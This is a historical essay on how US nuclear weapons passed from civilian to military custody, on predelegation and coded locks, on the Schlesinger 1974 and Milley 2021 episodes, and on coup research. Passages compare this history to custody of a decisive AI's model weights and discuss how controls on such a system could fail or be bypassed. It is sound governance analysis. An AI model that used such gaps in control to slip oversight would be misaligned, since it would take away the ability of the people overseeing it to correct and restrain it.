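In December 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to disperse weapons to operational bases at home and abroad. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Commission, had proposed that it keep custody of these weapons, but it yielded to the secretary of defense.

The Atomic Energy Commission kept more control over the largest bombs. In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that weapons above 600 kilotons, thirty times the yield of the bombs in the 1948 war plans, would remain in the Commission's custody even on military bases. (The Pentagon history dates the decision to 29 August, and the Commission's paper dates it to 20 August.) Small detachments of civilians went to the bases and locked up the capsules, and nobody could insert one unless a custodian approved and was present. But these civilians relied largely on military networks to communicate with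 the Commission.

The arrangement lasted less than two years in its original form. The Joint Chiefs complained that it slowed their forces. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, argued that a civilian aboard a warship, "however well disguised", might reveal to an enemy that the ship carried atomic weapons. In June 1956 the Commission agreed to use military officers as its custodians on ships and in transit, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended the practice to all dispersed sites. The weapons formally remained in civilian custody, but the commander of a bomber base or a warship could now be the Commission's custodian for weapons that his own unit would use.

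A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in releasing weapons. On 4 April 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon the Commission still held if the head of continental air defence or certain other senior commanders declared a "defense emergency". The transfer did not need the president's specific approval, and the Commission's custodians had to begin it when the notice reached them. An officer's declaration could therefore end civilian custody of the whole stockpile, even if the military held only a small share in peacetime.

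Eisenhower transferred the dispersed high-yield weapons in February 1959. A revised agreement in 1960 ended automatic transfer and required the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority to order the release and authenticate it with a code word. Individual commanders lost the power to release weapons, but the Joint Chiefs, who were also military officers, had it. According to the paper that Belk forwarded, the transfers set for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

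Wainstein and colleagues give these holdings (the percentages follow from their figures):

| Year | Atomic Energy Commission | Department of Defense | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | under 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
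| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

Wellerstein puts the stockpile at about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953, nearly all of them in civilian hands, and at about 18,000 when he left in 1961, with 90 percent in military hands. The Commission's holdings more than tripled between 1953 and 1959. Its share of the stockpile fell mainly because most of the additional weapons went to the military, and to a lesser extent because it gave up bombs it already had.

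The last step was a cost-saving measure. By 1966 the Commission held about 1,800 weapons at eight military sites. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, proposed transferring them to military custody, which would cut 36 positions and save $293,000 a year. The president agreed in February 1967.

### Why civilians gave up custody

Nearly every request for transfer cited readiness. In 1953 the Commission estimated that an order would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that this assumed ideal conditions and that soldiers would still have to collect the weapons. Such delays mattered more as the Soviet Union built bombs and then missiles. But readiness was the most acceptable argument a service could put in writing, so the files may understate how much the services simply wanted control of their most important weapon.

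War plans in 1955 called for commanders to use most of their atomic weapons in the first few days of a war, so the Joint Chiefs wanted the bombs dispersed and stored beside the aircraft, ready for use. Dispersal also made the stockpile harder to destroy, but it made civilian custody more expensive and awkward because every additional base or ship needed a custodian.

Weapon design also contributed to the change, but later. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear material built in, so civilians no longer had a capsule to withhold. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) mentions these weapons in the dispersal plan that Eisenhower approved in January 1959, but the military already held more than half the stockpile by mid-1958, so sealed designs cannot explain most of the change.

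Wellerstein also argues that the designs were a choice, and that engineers could have designed weapons to suit civilian custody if that had been the government's main concern. The later history of coded locks supports him, because engineers built a new form of control into the weapons once a president demanded it. Designing for civilian custody had a drawback, though. A separate capsule took time to install, which is an instance of the always/never dilemma.

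The Commission also resisted less over time. Lilienthal believed that the habits of an agency's first years would fix its later powers, and he defended civilian custody on principle. His successors either trusted the military more or thought the issue mattered less. They were also in a weaker position, since soldiers already did much of the Commission's work. According to the Commission's 1961 paper, "any concerted effort" to invoke civilian control ended in the spring of 1956.

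These causes reinforced one another, and the files do not show exactly how much each one mattered. Readiness probably mattered most, because it persuaded two presidents who had doubts. Truman had refused outright in 1948, and Eisenhower held back the largest weapons for more than three years.

### Predelegation

The 1952 agreement that widened military custody also stated that the president would authorise any use of the weapons and could attach conditions. Delegating that authority in advance (predelegation) weakened this safeguard.

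In April 1956, Eisenhower authorized in advance the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, because enemy bombers might pass out of range while an officer waited for an order. The secretaries of defense and state approved standard rules of engagement, and the government negotiated an interim agreement with Canada because the fighting might take place over Canadian territory. Wellerstein describes further directives from 1957 that let field commanders use nuclear weapons in certain situations without Eisenhower's explicit approval.

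Custody and predelegation together had a greater effect than either alone, because advance permission is of little use to a commander who does not hold the weapons. From 1956 the head of continental air defence could declare the emergency that released the Commission's weapons, and his forces had advance authority to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. Eisenhower had approved all of this, so an officer who fired within the rules would not have been defying him, even though the president would not have made the decision to fire.

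### Permissive action links

In late 1960 a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear sites in Europe. By then some allied aircraft and missiles carried complete American weapons, ready for quick launch. The United States still claimed custody, but for one type of missile this meant only that an American officer held one of two launch keys. The committee complained that the Pentagon had made such changes without promptly telling Congress. It recommended permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier, for all American weapons in NATO Europe.

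In April 1962, President Kennedy ordered the Commission to develop and produce the locks as soon as possible for weapons assigned to allied forces. A June 1965 directive required the locks on nuclear weapons in continental Europe for American as well as allied forces, with priority for those on alert.

Civilian custodians had once withheld the capsule. With sealed weapons, American custodians at allied sites could withhold an arming plug, without which the weapon would not detonate. But a custodian standing beside the weapon could be overpowered or persuaded to hand over the plug. The lock required a code instead, which the government could keep on another continent. The military could therefore possess a weapon, maintain it and load it on an aircraft while someone else kept the code needed to use it.

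The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) concluded that the Pentagon had won the battle for custody but was "soon to lose the war for control". That overstates how much control officers lost to civilians. Kennedy's order dealt first with allies, and the lock stops only people who lack the code. Under present procedure the Pentagon's command centre sends the codes with the launch order, so officers there can presumably obtain them. The lock would stop a bomber crew or a thief, but probably not the people who run the command centre. It would not stop an unlawful order from the president either, because the command centre would send the codes with the order.

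### Did civilian custody prevent any misuse?

No American officer is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, either while civilians held the stockpile or since, so the archival record does not show whether civilian or military custody was safer. The early years are a poor test in any case, because the country had few usable bombs and Truman told the commissioners in 1948 that he never wanted to order their use again.

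Wellerstein points out that the Commission did not keep the stockpile small and could not have guaranteed that the military would stay under control. But he thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special, and he suspects that a more casual attitude might have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. His suspicion concerns events that did not happen, and he credits the attitudes of the people in charge at least as much as the place where they kept the bombs.

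The clearest case of the Commission using its custody as a check came near the end of that custody. On 16 January 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower ordered it to transfer more weapons to the military. On 7 February its acting chairman told Kennedy that the Commission would hold the order back for a reasonable period so that he could review it. The commissioners were worried about deployments to foreign countries and the erosion of civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, told Kennedy that such transfers did not erode civilian control at all, because his department was under civilian leadership.

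Kennedy approved the plan in May, but without additional weapons for allied forces. The Commission held the weapons, so it had been able to give a new president about three months to reconsider his predecessor's decision. It had also delayed a lawful presidential order on its own initiative, though it did so openly and Kennedy could have overruled it at once. A body with this power can delay sound orders as well as unwise ones.

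### Bombs and model weights

Parts of this history could repeat with a decisive AI. Suppose Congress gave the system to a civilian agency but let the president lend it to the armed forces when national defence required. Each request would probably cite speed, as the requests for bombs did, and each might be reasonable on its own terms. If military staff also ran the system from day to day, the agency could end up like the eleven civilians at Site Baker, who had legal custody of weapons they could not operate without the soldiers. If the agency based its claim to custody on technical skill, it would lose the argument once the military had trained its own people. The military had trained about 1,500 people to work on nuclear weapons by 1950, two years after Bradbury had called soldiers incapable of the work.

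Other parts of the comparison fail because people can copy model weights. Truman could hand over nine bombs and leave more than 400 with the Commission. A government cannot hand over a small share of a model's capabilities in this way, because one complete copy gives a command everything the model can do, provided the command has the computers to run it. Keeping the original would not limit what the command did with its copy. The transfer of bombs took seventeen years, and presidents could pause it or attach conditions at each step. A transfer of weights could take an afternoon, and a later president could not be sure of reversing it.

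The computers are more like bombs, since auditors can count them. A civilian agency that controlled the computers might therefore keep some of the power the Commission had when it held the capsules. This would work only while the model needed more computing power than the military already had for other purposes.

Civilian custodians would also find it hard to lock up an AI that has to run all the time, such as one that defends networks. They would have to take part in its work continuously or leave its operators with free access. The Commission could keep the capsules locked away because nobody needed them on an ordinary day, and even then the military found the delay in getting them intolerable.

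Predelegation is also harder to limit when a system is in constant use. The advance authority granted in 1956 covered air defence, and an attacking bomber is easier to recognise than a hostile intrusion into a network.

A permissive action link controls only whether a weapon can detonate. A lock on an AI would have to distinguish permitted tasks from forbidden ones while the system was running. If a simple code unlocked the general's system so that it could remove malware from the telephone networks of three states, the system would also have the access it needed to shut those networks down.

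## Two case reports: Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Coded locks do little to stop an improper order from a president, because the Pentagon's command centre sends the codes along with the order. Two senior defence officials reportedly each tried to guard against such an order by asking officers to contact him before acting on it. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, did this in 1974, in the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did it in January 2021, two days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. Admirers credit the two men with providing a last safeguard against a dangerous president, and critics accuse them of taking the president's powers, but both sides often claim more than the evidence supports.

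### The instruction of July 1974

By July 1974 the Watergate scandal was close to ending Nixon's presidency. It had begun with a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters, which Nixon helped cover up. Schlesinger, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been secretary of defense for a year.

In the best-known version of the story, Schlesinger ordered the military to disregard White House orders unless he or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had cleared them. TIME printed this version as fact in a profile of Schlesinger. Another TIME article adds that he was especially concerned with nuclear orders. Nixon had reportedly alarmed people around him by saying that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes.

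The reporter Seymour Hersh described the episode in the Atlantic Monthly in 1983. A news agency summary of his article, UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983), gives a milder version, in which Schlesinger asked General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for a commitment that none of the chiefs would respond to a White House order to use force without immediately informing Schlesinger. Schlesinger's own later account falls between the two versions. In a 1991 interview with Pentagon historians, he recalled telling the military to send him any White House order that had not come through him, and not to act on it.

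These versions describe different acts. If the chiefs only had to inform Schlesinger of Nixon's orders, the orders could still take effect. If they had to wait for him, he could delay the orders. If they needed his clearance, he could veto the orders of the commander in chief, a power no law gave him.

In the earliest press reports, Schlesinger was worried about orders from Nixon "or one of his aides". A White House aide has no authority to command troops, so blocking an aide's order would protect civilian control rather than weaken it.

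### Where the story came from

The first reports appeared after Nixon resigned on 9 August. On 22 August the Washington Post wrote that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had kept watch for orders from outside the normal chain of command. Three days later the New York Times ran a similar story on its front page. A senior Pentagon official told the paper that Schlesinger had worried that someone in the White House might contact military units directly and order them to block the "constitutional process". The official called the concern hypothetical.

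Gerald Ford, the new president, was stunned to learn that Schlesinger himself was the source, in remarks at a lunch with reporters. Ford thought Schlesinger's conduct "inexcusable" because it implied that commanders might have taken part in something illegal. Since Schlesinger was the source, the two newspaper stories probably both rest on his account. *The Decline of Détente* (Christenson, Crain and Hunt, 2024), the official history of the period from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, covers this episode in its opening chapter, "Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense".

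Ford also heard from Brown that there had been no alert and that headquarters had no recorded messages from Schlesinger's office. The historian Gil Troy calls this answer legalistic in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* (The Daily Beast, 2017). Brown's reply did not rule out a spoken request, which would have left no recorded message.

Hersh's article added a second witness, an unnamed member of the Joint Chiefs, who recalled that Brown had passed on the request and that the chiefs "sat around looking at our fingernails". If they agreed on anything, he said, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued". He plainly did not admire Schlesinger, so he had little reason to invent a story that made Schlesinger look vigilant. But he spoke anonymously and years later, and he described the chiefs' shock without saying that they had agreed to do what Schlesinger asked.

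Hersh also reported some details that are less well supported. Joseph Laitin, a former press official under President Lyndon Johnson, asked Schlesinger that spring what would happen if Nixon refused to leave office and had troops surround the capital. Schlesinger later looked into how quickly the 82nd Airborne Division could reach the capital from North Carolina. He wanted a counterweight to the Marines, who had the strongest presence around Washington and whose commandant, General Robert Cushman, he distrusted. When a reporter asked Cushman about this in 1983, he laughed and said, "Oh God." Hersh's reporting seems to be the only source for these troop inquiries.

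Schlesinger may have feared a coup, but he may also have had the more ordinary motive of stopping other people from giving orders to his department. Nixon liked to go around his defense secretaries. In January 1973 he told Schlesinger's predecessor that he would keep seeing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in private occasionally. Kissinger also bypassed the secretary by telephoning officials two or three levels down in the Pentagon. In June 1974, during a feud with Kissinger, Schlesinger told his staff to accept no guidance from the State Department and to tell him if any arrived. His reported instruction about the White House a few weeks later was similar.

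The feud also makes the best-known version harder to believe. Schlesinger had just forbidden his staff to take guidance from Kissinger's department, so he is unlikely to have given Kissinger the power to clear military orders. The official history's account of the instruction mentions neither Kissinger nor nuclear weapons.

### The case against the story

History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* is the fullest rebuttal. The Watergate historian Stanley Kutler almost certainly wrote it. TIME credits him with its central point, and Troy cites a Kutler article called "The Imaginings of James Schlesinger". The rebuttal's last sentence also uses the word "imaginings".

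Kutler mainly argues that no document corroborates the story, which as far as he could tell came from Schlesinger himself. He examined three messages sent to American commanders around the resignation. On 8 August Brown advised more vigilance. On 9 August two messages went out under Schlesinger's name, one passing on Ford's thanks to the department and the other promising the new president its full support and loyalty. Kutler calls both boilerplate, and nothing he quotes from them suggests a plan to stop a coup. Brown's message is less clear, because it also urged commanders not to be too eager to carry it out, and Kutler admits he does not know what that meant.

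Officers Kutler interviewed more than a decade later resented the messages. Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor as chairman, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous" because no officer could act outside the proper form of command. General Bruce Palmer, who then headed the Readiness Command, found it insulting and said that civilian supremacy had been "bred into" him. Brown's legal aide doubted that commanders would have obeyed extraordinary orders from Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, because they held him in contempt.

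This testimony is useful evidence of what senior officers believed about themselves, but it does not refute the story. Moorer had already left the chairmanship and Palmer was in Florida, so they may not have heard about a private conversation between Schlesinger and Brown. Troy reasonably asks who would have put such an order on paper, but that argument also makes the story very hard to disprove. Kutler overstates the case against the story when he writes that no official supported Schlesinger's version, since Hersh's unnamed chief supported at least the core of it.

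Blaine Taylor, writing for the magazine publisher Warfare History Network, quotes Brown as confirming the account, but the quoted words mostly describe the normal process, in which troop orders have to pass through a high-level Pentagon command centre. If Brown was right, the chiefs would probably have learned of an order to a distant unit even without a special instruction.

*Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the OSD Historical Office's official history, credits Schlesinger in its last chapter with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. Its notes on the episode cite Ford's memoir, an interview with Schlesinger himself and an earlier official study. None of this evidence shows that Nixon meant to give such an order, so there may have been nothing for Schlesinger to prevent.

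| Claim about 1974 | Main support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger told reporters that he had watched for irregular White House orders | Ford's memoir and the press reports of August 1974 | Established |
| In July he asked Brown to make sure that he heard of such orders | Schlesinger's later statements and Hersh's unnamed chief | Likely |
| He told the military not to act on them | Schlesinger's 1991 interview | Possible, but on his word alone |
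| He looked into bringing troops to Washington | Hersh | Unproven |
| Kissinger could also clear orders | Later press summaries | Unproven and rather unlikely |
| He singled out nuclear orders | Later press summaries | Unproven |
| Commanders below the Joint Chiefs received the instruction | No known document | Unproven |
| Nixon planned to use force to stay in office | No known evidence | Unsupported |

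### Milley's calls to General Li

The Schlesinger story shaped how people described the events of 2021. In *Peril*, published that September, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa of the Washington Post wrote that Milley needed to contain Trump by "pulling a Schlesinger", in a passage quoted by Coffee or Die, a magazine about military life.

*Peril* relies on anonymous sources. Outside the Beltway's *Milley and Woodward Revisited* also quotes the writer Tanner Colby, who spent a year re-reporting one of Woodward's earlier books. Colby found that Woodward usually had the mechanics of an event more or less right but could badly distort its meaning. This is a reason for caution with *Peril*, because nobody seriously disputes that Milley made the calls or held the meeting, and the argument is mostly about what they meant.

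Milley called General Li Zuocheng of China's People's Liberation Army on 30 October 2020, four days before the presidential election, and again on 8 January 2021. Woodward and Costa write that he made the October call after seeing intelligence that the Chinese expected an American attack. He told Li that the American government was stable and would not attack. He reportedly added, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

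That promise is the most serious allegation against him. A president may lawfully order a surprise attack in some circumstances, and an officer who had promised to warn the target would have put his own policy above the president's. But a source who spoke to Axios remembered Milley saying, more vaguely, that both men would know if war was coming and that China had no need to strike first. If that account is right, Milley was describing how crises develop, without promising to reveal a plan.

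Milley's spokesman replied that the department's staff had coordinated all such calls, and that the calls served to prevent misunderstandings. Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense in January 2021, told Fox News that he had not authorised Milley's calls to China. Both statements could be true, because staff can coordinate a call without the secretary's personal approval. Miller took over the department only in November 2020, so he could not have authorised the October call.

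In *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, Greenberg and Jacobson (2021) asked specialists about Milley's conduct. The historian Richard Kohn said such calls fell within established practice, as long as officers did not violate American policy or their orders. James Joyner of Marine Corps University thought it sound to reassure a counterpart on the record, with other officials in the room, but would have considered it "highly inappropriate" for Milley to say that he would refuse an order to attack.

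### The call with Nancy Pelosi and the meeting on 8 January

On the morning of 8 January, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, telephoned Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley writes in his memorandum that she "made various personal references characterizing the President". He told her that the president is the only person who can order a launch but does not launch the weapons alone. He repeatedly assured her there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch.

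The book's version of his assurance was broader. A letter in Arms Control Today quotes a passage in which Milley guaranteed that "we're not going to do anything illegal or crazy". Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* gives another, in which he also ruled out anything immoral or unethical.

These extra words change what he was promising. An officer who says the military will not carry out an illegal launch is stating the law, but a foolish order may still be lawful, so an officer who also rules out a "crazy" launch is claiming a right to judge the president's policy. Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong applies to orders that are foolish but lawful. Milley does not repeat the word "crazy" in his memorandum.

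Woodward and Costa also report that Milley agreed with Pelosi about Trump's mental state. Milley testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September 2021 that he had told her he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the president". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Milley was answering a public accusation and had strong reason to give the more cautious account, but he testified openly, whereas the book's sources are anonymous.

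After the call, Milley held a short meeting in his office. According to his memorandum, he brought in the vice chairman, the director of the Joint Staff, its heads of intelligence and operations, and the watch officer from the National Military Command Center, among others. He says they reviewed launch procedures that the staff practise every day. In the book's account, he told them that only the president could give the order but that he too had to be involved ("I'm part of that procedure"), and that they were to follow the procedure whatever any caller told them.

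Milley also writes that he immediately told Miller about Pelosi's call. This differs from a secret plot because Miller was the civilian directly above him. But Milley does not say whether he told Miller about the meeting or about what he was going to tell the officers there.

### The chain of communication and the decision conference

Milley accepts that he was outside the chain of command, so his defence depends on what he calls the chain of communication. The chain of communication often runs through the same offices as the chain of command, but it determines only who passes on an order and who learns of it.

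Civilians gave Milley his place in the chain of communication. Trump had signed a plan for the combatant commands that sent messages between the president or the secretary of defense and the commanders through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". The chairman also runs the military command system for the president and the secretary and writes its emergency procedures. An officer in this position has no right to stop an order, but he would normally learn of it before the forces acted.

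Milley adds that the procedures for nuclear weapons require a decision conference. The main participants are the secretary of defense, the chairman and legal counsel. They confirm that the order comes from the president, make sure he is fully informed, and discuss whether the strike would be lawful and proportionate. Nothing in Milley's description gives any of them a vote, so if they all advised against a strike and the president confirmed a lawful order, the order would stand.

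Outside experts describe the requirement as weaker than Milley does. Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College told Greenberg and Jacobson that nothing prevents the president or the secretary from giving the order directly to the head of Strategic Command, the combatant command in charge of nuclear forces. That officer would have to judge for himself whether the order was legal. Axios likewise reports that the president does not have to consult the chairman.

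One possible explanation is that the conference binds the staff but not the president. Many of the rules Milley cites are directives from a president or a defense secretary, so a president could presumably change them or order his staff to skip a step. Most of these documents are secret, so outsiders cannot determine whether this explanation is correct.

Feaver suggested a test to Greenberg and Jacobson. An order that followed the normal protocol would come through the chairman, so if one arrived by another route, the recipients should treat this as a warning sign and investigate before acting. Under this test, the chairman's absence would not make an order unlawful.

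### Whether Milley overstepped

The critics include specialists with no obvious wish to defend Trump. In Talking Points Memo's *Milley ‘Eroded’ Civilian Control Of Military With Trump-Era Crisis Actions*, Cohn called Milley's reported conduct a clear erosion of civilian control, because he was "inserting himself into a process" in which he had no official or statutory role. She also objected that he seemed to commit the country to a policy towards China without instructions from the president. Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, said Milley was mistaken if he believed a launch order had to go through him. Alexander Vindman, an Army officer who had testified in Trump's first impeachment inquiry, called on Milley to resign.

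Carrie Lee of the Army War College argues in Good Authority that, in the longer term, presidents who suspect a chairman is working against them may stop asking for honest advice. Later officers might also cite Milley as a precedent when ignoring a president for worse reasons. Lee accepts that a president might be unfit to give a launch order, but thinks the remedy is more civilian oversight, not more military discretion.

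Milley's defenders argue that he restated an existing procedure. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org told Greenberg and Jacobson that officers have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, so they can reasonably discuss what such an order might look like. Even Cohn said that no rule limited what the chairman could discuss with commanders, and that everything depended on what he told them.

The national security commentator Adam Silverman, quoted in Outside the Beltway, offered a bolder defence. He argued that civilian control had itself partly broken down by January 2021, because the department had no Senate-confirmed secretary and acting officials held several other civilian posts. Outside the Beltway rejects this, arguing that Congress and the courts decide whether an acting official holds office lawfully. If officers decided this, they could escape civilian control by declaring their superiors illegitimate.

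The critics are right if Milley told the officers that no launch could go ahead without his agreement, because he had no such authority. The defenders are right if he only told them to follow the written procedure and keep him informed. The reported phrase "part of that procedure" fits both readings. Milley's account is weaker because it does not say who may bypass the chairman, but this omission does not prove that he intended to block a lawful order.

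Public opinion does little to settle the matter, because many people seem to judge an officer's resistance by their view of the president he is resisting. Lee cites a 2019 survey in which Americans who disapproved of Trump were 60 to 80 percent more likely to want civilian leaders to defer to military judgement on the use of force. In 2013, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans were three times as likely to support deference to the military.

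On 20 January 2025, hours before he left office, Joe Biden preemptively pardoned Milley. Later that month Pete Hegseth, Trump's new defense secretary, withdrew Milley's security detail, suspended his clearance and asked the department's inspector general to review his conduct, which could lead to a reduction in his retired rank. These were decisions by politicians on opposite sides of the dispute, and they don't establish what Milley told the officers in his office.

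### A civilian inside the chain of command and an officer outside it

Schlesinger was a civilian in the chain of command, and his instruction would have made the chiefs choose between obeying him and obeying another civilian, Nixon. Nixon outranked him, so if Schlesinger had blocked a genuine presidential order, he would have undermined elected authority. But officers who obeyed Schlesinger would still have been following a Senate-confirmed civilian. His case is therefore mainly about whether the civilian leadership can check itself.

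Only Milley's case bears directly on whether the military obeys civilians, because he was an officer. If he had held up a lawful launch order, a soldier would have overruled an elected president. His critics can therefore fairly hold him to a stricter standard than Schlesinger, even though the known facts about him are less dramatic. Milley says he told nobody to disobey an order, whereas Schlesinger openly said he had told the military not to act.

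The nuclear expert Bruce Blair, whom Greenberg and Jacobson cite, explained that the designers of the launch protocol in the early 1960s worried more about rogue officers than about a rogue president. They limited authority to a few people and made sure that some of them were civilians. Schlesinger and Milley both feared a rogue president, which the designers had considered less likely, and had to improvise within a system built to guard against rogue officers.

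Nobody knows whether either improvisation would have worked. Nixon gave no known order to use troops or nuclear weapons to stay in power, and Trump gave no known launch order in January 2021, so the officers concerned never had to choose whether to telephone a superior first. The two cases don't show that they would have called, that the superior would have answered in time, or that a determined president would have backed down. Other similar requests may have stayed secret. These two became public because Schlesinger talked to reporters and Woodward and Costa's sources talked to them.

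Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former adviser to the national security adviser Susan Rice, told Talking Points Memo that the real problem in January 2021 was the political question of whether the country trusted the president its electoral system had chosen. She would have been less troubled by Milley's conduct if he had also taken his concerns to the president, the cabinet and Congress. The cabinet and Congress had the lawful means to remove or restrain a president, and a telephone call could at most have given them time to act.

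### The telephone call as a check

The safeguard Schlesinger and Milley had in mind was informal and simple. An officer who received an unusual order would telephone someone before carrying it out. This helps only if the order reaches a person who is able to pause, notices that something is wrong, and knows whom to call. Someone with enough authority must also answer, and there must be time for the conversation.

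The number of people who handle the order therefore matters. Suppose five officers handle it in turn, and each has a 30 percent chance of questioning an improper order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one questions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single operator. The 30 percent is invented, and real officers influence one another, so five who have watched their colleagues comply give less protection than the calculation suggests.

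The same people also delay lawful orders, which is another form of the always/never dilemma. If each of the five independently questions 5 percent of lawful orders, together they will delay about 23 percent of them.

Near the end of Trump's first term, a lawful order met the same suspicion. According to an Axios account quoted in the comments on the Outside the Beltway article, a courier brought Miller a one-page memo on 11 November 2020 in which Trump ordered all American forces to leave Somalia by the end of the year and Afghanistan by 15 January. The memo had bypassed the usual process, and many senior officials pushed back. By Feaver's test they had good reason to check it, but the order was genuine, and a president may lawfully bring troops home. Once they had confirmed that Trump meant it, further delay without his agreement would have been shirking.

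If software carried out the order, it could still check the code at least as reliably as a watch officer can. But a valid code establishes only that the order comes from the president. The participants in the decision conference also discuss whether the strike is lawful and whether the president understands what he is ordering. A program that only checks the code would execute the order without that discussion.

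Designers could try to build the telephone call into the system. If an order arrived by an unusual route, for example, the software could hold it and alert the secretary, the chairman and the leaders of Congress. This would turn Feaver's warning sign into a fixed rule, and the software would apply it every time, which a frightened officer might not. But the designers would have to specify in advance what counts as unusual. An improper order that came through the normal route with a plausible legal opinion attached would not set off the alert.

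Such a rule would also be easier for a president to find than a private understanding. Schlesinger needed only one conversation with Brown, and historians still argue about whether it took place. With software, he would have needed a technician to change the settings, which would probably have left a record. Because the rule would be visible, Congress could debate it, and no official could secretly give himself a veto. But a president who planned to misuse the system could have the rule removed beforehand, and it would be harder for him to remove the doubts of two hundred people.

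The engineers who maintain the system might still refuse to help, and an AI model might question an order if its developers had trained it to. Neither would fully replace an officer who can telephone to check an order. An engineer who is not involved in carrying out the order may hear of it too late, and whoever retrains the model can remove that behavior.

In the example where the president orders a general to cut communications in three states, a human staff would need time to prepare the operation. The general's deputy could use that time to call the secretary of defense or a committee chairman in Congress. If the president could send the order directly to the AI system, it might carry it out within seconds, before the deputy knew about it.

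## Comparative evidence: coups, rival forces and nuclear arsenals

Schlesinger and Milley each prepared for an order that never came. Coups supply more evidence because soldiers in hundreds of them had to choose whom to obey. Political scientists have counted coup attempts since 1950 and compared successful attempts with failed ones. Very few took place in states with nuclear weapons, but those few show how much possession of the country's most powerful weapon mattered in a fight over its government.

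### What counts as a coup

Much recent research on coups builds on the count in Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. The paper defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. The definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions and plots that the police uncover before anyone acts. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary.

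Powell and Thyne's "Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010" draws on fourteen earlier lists, which together named 2,141 possible coups. Merging overlapping entries left 1,259 to check. In 377 cases at least two lists agreed on the date and outcome, and newspapers and other records confirmed another 73. Most of the rest were plots, rumours, fighting by rebels outside the state, or events that could not be verified. Seven cases missing from the older lists brought the total to 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

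Other researchers get similar results. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) rechecked the cases and extended the period to 2017. They dropped 34 events from the Kentucky list, added 37 and required plotters to hold power for ten days. They still found 477 attempts and 229 successes. The six datasets they compare cover slightly different periods and put the success rate between 40 and 51 percent.

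These datasets cover only one part of the problem, the risk that officers would try to replace the president. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which a leader already in office seized further powers (a self-coup), because nobody was trying to unseat the chief executive. If the general in the example obeyed an unlawful order from the president to cut off three states, her action would therefore not count as a coup, even if it ended democracy in the country. Refusing the order would not count either if she left him in office.

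### A coup as a coordination game

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why some coups succeed and others collapse within hours. According to Orbach's summary in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh thinks most officers try to back the side they expect other officers to back. Singh rejects two older views, that a coup is a battle the stronger side wins and that it is a kind of election in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to avoid being on the losing side, and they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

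Suppose, as an invented example, that an officer gains 2 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails. If he stays loyal, he gains nothing when the coup fails and loses 4 when it succeeds. If he puts the chance of success at *p*, joining is worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and loyalty is worth −4*p*, so he does better by joining if *p* is above 62.5 percent. If he likes the government enough to count joining as a further loss of 1, whether or not the coup succeeds, the threshold rises to about 69 percent. A broadcast that convinced him everyone else had already joined could change his estimate of *p* by far more than those 6 percentage points.

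This is why plotters usually try to seize the radio and television stations first. According to Singh, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, rather than to justify themselves. Even if the claim is false when they make it, it may become true because officers believe it.

Rank matters for the same reason. Singh divides coup attempts into those from the top of the military, usually led by generals, those from the middle, led by majors and colonels who command fighting units, and those from the bottom, led by captains, junior officers or enlisted men. About half of the attempts in his data succeeded (238 of 471), and the chance of success rose with the leaders' rank, from below half for attempts from the bottom to above half for attempts from the top. Generals often command fewer troops directly than colonels do, but they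 can call meetings, telephone other commanders and make the coup look like a decision of the whole army.

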